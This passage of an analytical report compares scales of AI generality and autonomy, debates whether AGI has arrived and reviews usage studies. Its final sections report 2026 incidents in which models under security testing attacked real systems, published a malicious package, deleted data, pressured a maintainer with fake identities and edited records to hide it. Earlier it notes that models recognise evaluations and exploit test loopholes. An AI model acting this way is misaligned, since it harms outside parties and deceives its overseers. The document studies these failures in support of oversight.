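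The same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, based on the person's role. At level 1 the AI is a tool that automates small pieces of a task, as a grammar checker does. At level 2 it is a consultant, which does substantial work when someone asks. At level 3 it is a collaborator, and at level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person guides it. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose which level to use. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation even when driverless cars are on sale.

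### Finer grades for agents

Morris's "narrow" column includes both self-driving cars, which have to plan routes, obey traffic rules and avoid obstacles, and AlphaGo, which only plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can reasonably forecast an agent's impact without knowing its degree of generality. Their scale runs from no ability at all (G.0) through a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2) and several domains that need different abilities (G.3), to most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all of them (G.5).

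For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. An A.1 system automates one task under direct oversight. An A.2 system automates several, but a person has to stay engaged and ready to take over. An A.3 system does most things alone and asks for input on critical decisions. An A.4 system needs no help in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system never has any oversight. They also grade the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and its efficacy, which is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.

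They then rated four systems. ChatGPT-3.5 scored A.2 for autonomy and G.3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with access to tools such as a web browser, scored one level higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but the same on generality. A Waymo driverless car was more autonomous than either (A.4) and less general (G.2). The four cases were hand-picked and rated by judgement, but they support the view that generality and autonomy can vary separately, at least in systems below human level.

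Unlike Morris's scale, the finer scale sets no standard of success. It requires an agent to "operate successfully" in a domain, so a mediocre translator and an excellent one can get the same grade. Morris and colleagues had raised this problem in reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they were so broad. Morris's group answered that a model's breadth is not yet enough if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct.

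"Autonomy" is also ambiguous. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that some definitions, including one in an international standard for AI vocabulary, use the word to mean the absence of human oversight, while others use it to mean the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) deals only with the first sense, which concerns permission rather than skill. It keeps the model, the tools and the user's request fixed and varies the user's role across five levels, from operating the agent to merely observing it, so the same coding model can appear at every level. Companies also blur the two senses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which stresses a model's control over its own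 process and tools.

### Four systems on both scales

The table places a chatbot, a coding agent, a protein-structure model and a hypothetical superintelligence on the two sets of scales. The chatbot's grades and AlphaFold's performance level come from the two papers. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Performance and breadth (Morris) | Autonomy (Morris) | Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
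|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in its early versions | Emerging, general | 2, consultant | G.3 | A.2 |
| Coding agent of late 2026 | General, with the level depending on its work outside software | 4, expert, on long tasks | G.3 or G.4 | A.3 or A.4, depending on its permissions |
| AlphaFold | Superhuman, narrow | 1 or 4 | G.1 | A.1 |
| Superintelligence | Superhuman, general | Any, up to 5 | G.5 | Any, up to A.5 |

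The coding agent is hard to place because its most impressive work has little effect on its overall level. If it programs better than 99% of professionals, its performance is Exceptional on one kind of task, but its overall level still depends on how well it does most other kinds.

Morris's autonomy table gives protein folding as an example of level 4, where the AI leads and a person guides. In practice, a scientist enters a sequence of amino acids into AlphaFold and receives a structure, which is closer to using a tool. AlphaFold 3 is general-purpose by Bengio's definition, so the same family of models can fall under a rule about general-purpose AI and at the bottom of a scale of generality.

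The definition of superintelligence specifies breadth and performance but not autonomy. A superintelligence that only answered questions would be a G.5 system at A.2, though MIRI would doubt that anybody could keep it there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. No superintelligence could meet the last condition.

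### A percentage score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to replace levels with a number. Their many co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", leaving physical skills and economic value out of the definition.

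Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide what that versatility includes. Psychologists built the theory from a century of statistical work on which human test scores rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. The researchers took ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and specified tasks for the narrower ones, such as recalling a story after a delay or finding the anomaly in a video. The tasks are descriptions with examples, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, although two graders may reach different totals.

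| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

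These scores describe models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but the profile is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so each conversation started almost from nothing. Developers compensated by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once or by connecting them to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. A sceptical engineer could answer that people also use notebooks to remember things. Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that rereading everything takes too much computation if a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

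The total is the weakest part of the scheme. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory. Its speed adds nine points to its total, though it may be unable to retain anything from one session to the next. The choice of formula can also decide the result, since GPT-5's ten scores average 57% but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero.

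Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. But their abstract reports the totals, and a regulator or journalist looking for a threshold will naturally use the single number.

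### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once every leading model scores 98% on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, and a newer, harder one has no results for older models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its Capabilities Index to combine many benchmarks into one continuous scale.

The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* has an unknown capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has an unknown difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

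score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

The expected score is one half when capability equals difficulty. A computer fits *C*, *D* and *α* to all the known results at once. A model doesn't need a score on every test, provided that enough tests are shared between models. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, as with degrees Celsius, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

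In a brief dated 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch estimates that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

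The index is good evidence that models are improving and that the pace has not slowed. It is much weaker evidence of generality, because the formula represents each model's ability with a single number, *C*. Two models with the same *C* have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is excellent at mathematics but can't read a map and the other has the opposite strengths. In the formula, this difference counts as error. If most of the underlying benchmarks concern mathematics, code and expert knowledge, a score of 174 mostly reflects ability in those areas.

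### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to autonomy. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then let an AI agent try the same tasks alone. Agents succeed less often as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

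If *h* is the 50% horizon, a simple curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* determines how quickly success falls off. Take an agent with a horizon of eight hours and, for illustration, set *β* at 1. It completes half of the eight-hour tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only two hours, for 95% it is about 25 minutes, and for 99% about five. A horizon of a working day therefore doesn't mean that an employer can leave the agent alone for a day. It also explains how one report can describe agents as reliable for half an hour while another describes the same agents as capable of several hours' work.

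*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached nearly seven hours by December 2026. Agents now often finish day-long software tasks, so progress seems to have at least kept up with the trend. Long horizons are expensive to measure precisely because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each new task.

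Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this method as a way to gauge the complexity of an agent's goals. That is a fair reading, because a long task has more steps, more choices and more chances to go wrong. The horizon measures an agent's skill at working autonomously, not its permission to do so. It also covers a limited range of work. A programming task with an automatic check at the end is unlike a day of negotiating with a supplier whose position keeps changing.

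### Depth, jaggedness and benchmark validity

The mathematical proofs of 2026, including that of the Riemann hypothesis in November, avoid a common weakness of benchmarks, because nobody could have trained a model on answers that did not yet exist. They are very strong evidence of depth but add little evidence of breadth, since mathematics is one domain, and an unusual one in which a computer can often check each step. Under Morris's rules, a system that is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at most other things remains at a low level. Under Hendrycks's scheme, the proofs would add no points, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025.

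Jagged capability means that one can't simply infer an AI system's breadth from its depth. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly count the cups on a table, but the same inference fails for AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. These gaps may close quickly, but examiners will still be unable to assume that a system can do easier tasks because it passed a few hard ones.

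Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, make a more basic objection. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, but its rooms are arbitrary and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same fault, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose it for a particular setting. Such benchmarks therefore lack construct validity, meaning that they do not represent well what they claim to measure. Raji and colleagues examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, and found that convenience had shaped the choice of tasks more than any theory of seeing or understanding had. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's earlier observation that many researchers had competed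 to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

They set artificial general intelligence aside and asked only whether a benchmark can measure general ability within a skill such as vision. If it can't, the claim that one can measure general intelligence is even harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection by taking their tasks from a theory of cognition and not depending on any one dataset. But the theory groups abilities that go together in people, and a jagged model can be strong in one of those abilities and weak in another. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that researchers must check whether psychological tests are valid for computers before relying on them.

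No benchmark measures generality itself, but benchmarks can sample a model's abilities. A model that passes many unrelated tests, including some its developers have never seen, is probably broader than one that fails them.

Test results are less informative when a system reacts to being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Exploiting loopholes can make a model look more capable than it is. Recognising a test is a greater problem when the test measures conduct, such as whether an agent respects limits on its authority, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so otherwise. Maths questions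 are less affected because a model can't fake a correct proof, though it could in principle withhold a correct answer. Tests of generality are therefore more reliable than tests of whether a system will stay within the autonomy people have granted it.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are already AGI. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes their evidence as three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is ordinary conversation. In a separate study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues thought that models had passed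 both tiers. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they considered too much to ask, since hardly any people achieve it.

Much of their case consists of rejecting proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it need not be perfect, since no person's intelligence is, and that it need not resemble or exceed a human mind. They also note that people judge one another's intelligence from behavior, without examining anyone's brain. Nor do they think general intelligence requires autonomy. In a passage that a commenter quotes below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

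In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this mistakes success on tests for the flexible competence that AGI originally meant. Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would miss this difference. They also cited small economic effects, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This evidence is weaker because firms can be slow to adopt a capable system.

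Another part of their reply is now out of date. They discounted AI solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, sometimes on questions that were merely obscure. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which was one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The autumn's results reach into Chen's third tier, at least in mathematics, but they don't show that models have learned when to withhold judgement about a newspaper.

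Other replies concern what happens inside the machine. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people have to infer intelligence in one another because nobody fully understands the brain, whereas a language model is known to work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which explains its behaviour without any intelligence. He would accept AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. It is hard to see how any computer could meet this demand. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it finds a proof, any more than knowing that neurons fire explains how a person does. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used a cleaner example, a gigantic look-up table that holds a good answer to every possible question. It would pass any typed test without intelligence, which shows that conduct and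 intelligence are different concepts. The distinction matters less for governance, since a look-up table that could break into a bank would need as much regulation as a mind that could.

Other critics object to the definition. Another commenter there, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people do, but later dismiss a requirement of bodily skill as human-centred bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another, which is close to what the jagged profiles show. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, a philosophical theory of mind, and remarks that AGI is here "if we squint".

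*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would produce it, and that audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence of progress. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more narrowly that rising scores cannot show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test for all of them. The narrower claim is easy to accept, but an impossibility argument has to specify which tasks will stay out of reach. If it names none, it neither implies nor rules out any capability that a regulator might care about.

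The label can still affect policy. *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for Governing Synthetic Minds* (Ning and Ding, 2026) cites Chen's claim in a proposal for graded digital personhood, under which the most autonomous and socially embedded systems would have a charter of rights and responsibilities. None of the three tiers of evidence supports this proposal. Solving problems at doctoral level is not evidence that a system can bear responsibility or that anything is good or bad for it.

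### Consequences for the two framings

The future-system framing assumes that AI can exceed human ability, which the proofs support in mathematics. It also assumes that one system can be both broadly competent and able to work independently. Coding agents largely confirm this second assumption, because a single general model can now both hold a conversation and program for a day without supervision.

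The idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment has held up less well. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can produce a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated attacks on power grids. A law that took effect only when a panel declared AGI could therefore come too late. Morris and colleagues expected that below the Expert level, most risk would come from what people did with AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not instructed to, so either they had already reached the Expert level or agents below it can cause serious unintended harm.

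The weakness of benchmarks supports the current-system framing. For example, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in the hands of ordinary users, who found it hard to write good prompts. If test scores are a poor guide to performance in use, someone has to study how people use these systems.

But the framing was often based on the assumption that a person directs each step, as was true of the chatbots of 2023, unlike an agent that works for a day between instructions. Findings about chatbots don't necessarily apply to such agents, or vice versa, even when both run on the same model.

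Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing an agent for each deployment, because new tools or permissions can change its grades even if the model stays the same. They would also apply different rules to different grades. A system with little autonomy might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A system's generality would help determine whether a single sector's regulator could manage its risks or whether rules had to apply across all sectors.

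## Studies of generative systems in use

A test measures how well a system does tasks set by researchers. Researchers learn little from it about what people ask the system to do, how closely people supervise it or what happens afterwards. The companies that run these systems have logs of the requests and the supervision, and since 2025 they have published analyses of millions of conversations and actions. These analyses are the best evidence available to people who use the current-system framing, but their methods rely on assumptions, most of which date from the chatbot era.

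Researchers who classify messages usually assume that a person typed each one. Those who grade answers assume that a person will read each answer before it has any effect, and lists of harms usually require an identified victim. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) explicitly distinguishes generative AI, which is reactive and "waiting for a prompt", from an agent, which pursues a goal. Many products now do both, so one company's logs can contain a request for a recipe and a day of unattended programming.

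### What people ask chatbots for

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They had a language model label one message from each conversation, so that no person read the messages. In 49% of messages, users asked for information or advice. In 40%, they wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, which the researchers call "doing", and in the other 11% they expressed a view or feeling. Doing made up 56% of work-related messages, and most of that was writing. By June 2025, 73% of all messages were unrelated to paid work.

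When half of all use is asking questions, most of the expected harm comes from people believing bad answers. Accuracy, privacy and consumer protection then seem like the natural priorities, and containment seems irrelevant.

The word "doing" can mislead, though, because it covers tasks such as editing an email, even if ChatGPT only returns text for the user to paste. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a technology moving "beyond answers and into action", and its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. That difference between settings doesn't show a change over time, and Chatterji and colleagues had found asking growing faster than doing. The consumer figures could also easily miss a real shift to agents, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts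 and Codex, the company's coding agent.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, divides conversations into automation, where the person hands over a task with little further input (as in "translate this document"), and augmentation, where the person and the model work on the task together. Anthropic (2026) classified 45% of November 2025 conversations on its chat site as automated and 52% as augmented. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation came near the bottom, because the original text determines most of the translation, and building a website came near the top. A conversation can therefore be completely automated with hardly any autonomy, so the 45% is not the share of work that Claude does independently.

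The same report acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. In its comparison of products, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products, while the median session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Claude Code still had more autonomy when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same model. A study of a model in one product is thus a poor guide to how much autonomy people give it in another.

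### How much people delegate to agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring the share of AI actions that are unsupervised. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on Claude, and used Claude to classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half concerned software engineering.

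The remaining 27% of actions showed no sign of human involvement. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so they treat the 73% as an upper bound. But that figure could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests with no real target. The percentages are shares of actions, not of agents, so a long coding job counts for much more than a short errand.

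The 0.8% figure is the most reassuring number but may be the least informative, because Anthropic could not link its customers' calls into whole sessions and so judged each action separately. Many actions that are reversible individually can still have a combined effect that nobody can undo.

People were also less involved in harder tasks, taking part in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. In Claude Code, new users let the agent proceed without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, since users might just click through the approvals without any added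 protection. That is plausible for code, which people can test before they use it. However, an interruption doesn't show that the user caught the mistake that mattered, experienced users may be attempting harder projects, and Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The study covers only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It excludes automated runs, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably the most autonomous part of it.

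OpenAI's figures for Codex show how fast delegation can grow. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, had a model estimate how long each requested task would take an experienced person. The share of individual users in their sample who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These figures measure what users requested, not whether Codex completed it.

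Johnston and colleagues also compare groups of users. In June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the text that individual users got from Codex and ChatGPT together, 63.3% for business customers and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. At the top of the range, OpenAI employees ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents at once, whereas about two thirds of outside users never ran two together. Johnston and colleagues argue that the groups would look much more alike if adoption depended only on what the model can do. Training, access to files and management also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but they would find it harder to explain how quickly OpenAI changed, with functions such as legal and recruiting going from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. However, rapid adoption is easiest at an AI company whose staff have unlimited free use.

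These numbers all come from companies reporting on their own products, as The Next Web pointed out about the Codex paper. Researchers without access to the logs need other data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classifies 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents to use. This covers many companies, but the tools available are only indirect evidence of what people use agents for.

### Benefits and harms

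Users report large benefits. In an Anthropic survey linked to usage data from about 9,700 people, 86% reported working faster, 69% reported better work and 68% said they learned more. But the sample consists of regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, and anyone who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it. People are also poor judges of whether their own skills are eroding, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, summarised by Johnston and colleagues, workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved meaningful time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the amount or mix of their work changed. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the survey because it compared workers with and without the tool, and it found smaller benefits.

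Researchers can also use logs to check whether a task ended well. In its study of agentic coding, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions whose users appeared to be novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or better. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as those in software jobs (29% against 34%). So the benefit seems real and fairly widespread, but depends on understanding the problem. The researchers could not see whether anyone later used the code.

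Harms are harder to count because the people affected often don't appear in the data. The best-known case is Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI companions. Parents have sued the company over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

A lawsuit can examine one person's conversations in detail, which no usage study does, but it has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a teenager's life. It also can't show how often such harm occurs, which requires broader data.

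Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and role play. They contrast this with an earlier study, based on online posts, that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. These low shares are weak grounds for dismissing worries about AI companions. The sample excludes people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and deleted conversations, so it lacks much of the data needed to study harm to minors. ChatGPT is also a different product from a companion app. Even 1.9% amounts to about 50 million messages a day, based on the 2.6 billion that people sent daily in June 2025.

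Fraud is hard to measure because much of it goes undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. Such case studies are good evidence that criminals use generative models and of how they use them. They cannot show whether fraud has increased, because a company that improves its detection will report more cases even if fraud stays constant, and criminals who avoid detection will not appear in the report.

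Present harm is poorly measured, so the current-system framing is less firmly grounded in observation than its supporters sometimes suggest. These gaps don't support the future-system framing, but they are a reason to measure present harm better, for instance by giving outside researchers access to data about minors under strict privacy rules.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models they were testing had attacked real systems outside the test. The cases differ in how much the testers had done to let it happen.

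Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Those models went on to hack Hugging Face. Anthropic had also meant to keep its models offline, but a mistake in a partner's test environment left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models it tested internet access.

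Anthropic's tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts included a statement that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were in bounds. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the site that supplies most software written in Python. It needed an email address to open an account. It first tried to find a way to pay for a phone number and, when that failed, found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was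 a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

AISI found its own case on 28 July, when a security alarm flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

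### Misconfigured software or early loss of control

Each framing suggests an obvious interpretation of these events. Someone who studies present systems would say that careless testers gave hacking tools a hard target and an open connection, and would call for better engineering. Someone who expects much stronger systems would say that the agents acted outside human direction to achieve an outcome, and that the remedy must include slowing development until developers can prevent such behavior.

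Plenty of evidence supports the first reading. The testers had switched off safeguards that public products include. At AISI, some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented its incidents. It also initially called them closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet around them was simulated.

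Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and edited what the model could see. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that people might be harmed, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and calls both misalignment. In October, AISI's follow-up *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* used similar terms for AISI's own case.

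The configuration explains how an agent got out, but not why models behaved so differently in the same configuration. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

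Some of the findings also fit poorly with the loss-of-control reading, because they don't look like the behaviour of a system that resists its operators. The agents were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond them. At AISI, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The newer models' lower rates also conflict with the simple view that more capable models are less controllable, although part of the improvement may be because those models recognise the test.

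Both sides overstate some of the facts. Anthropic's finding that its models neither concealed evidence nor coordinated applies only to its four incidents. At AISI, besides the edited activity, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. This is a simple form of coordination, but it happened through what was left on a public website rather than through a shared plan.

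Loss of control means that AI acts outside human direction and that people cannot readily regain control. These incidents clearly meet the first condition. They don't meet the second if the time taken to regain control is counted from when somebody noticed. But the activity at AISI had been going on since 25 July, and Anthropic found its earliest incident, from January, only in August. Regaining control within an hour is less reassuring when the loss went unnoticed for seven months.

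The most defensible reading is that the testers' mistakes gave the models an opportunity and the models' dispositions determined what they did with it. This reading supports adopting isolation and live monitoring now, which both framings can accept. It also supports work on the models' dispositions, because the next operator to make a configuration mistake may not be a safety institute with an alarm in place. It does not show that a stronger model would resist being switched off.

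### Rare events, hidden systems and unused abilities

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, or 8%, should not be applied to anything else. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because some agents used what others had left. Anthropic's search found four incidents in roughly 481 million transcripts, a ratio that, by contrast, probably understates the risk. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough possible signs of internet access for a closer look, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone.

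A system with no recorded incidents can still have an incident rate that matters at scale. If an event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ten thousand runs without an incident are therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 incidents a day at a million runs a day. For a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, no realistic amount of observation can show that the risk is low enough. Showing that requires an argument for why the system would not act in a way that causes it, or a barrier that prevents the harm if the system does.

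Incident databases also affect which AI failures get counted. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into "incidents", which involve actual harm, and "hazards", which might lead to it. *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, an OECD entry about a bill, mentions the breach at OpenAI. The monitor automatically labels the entry a "hazard" because the coverage reports no actual harm to people, property or rights. That definition is sensible for counting injuries, but aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a count restricted to harm would leave out the failures that people worried about future systems most want to know about.

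Public usage data also cover only products on sale. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, and outsiders know what it did only because the company chose to publish. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Such arrangements can let outsiders study unreleased systems, but so far they depend on the developer's consent.

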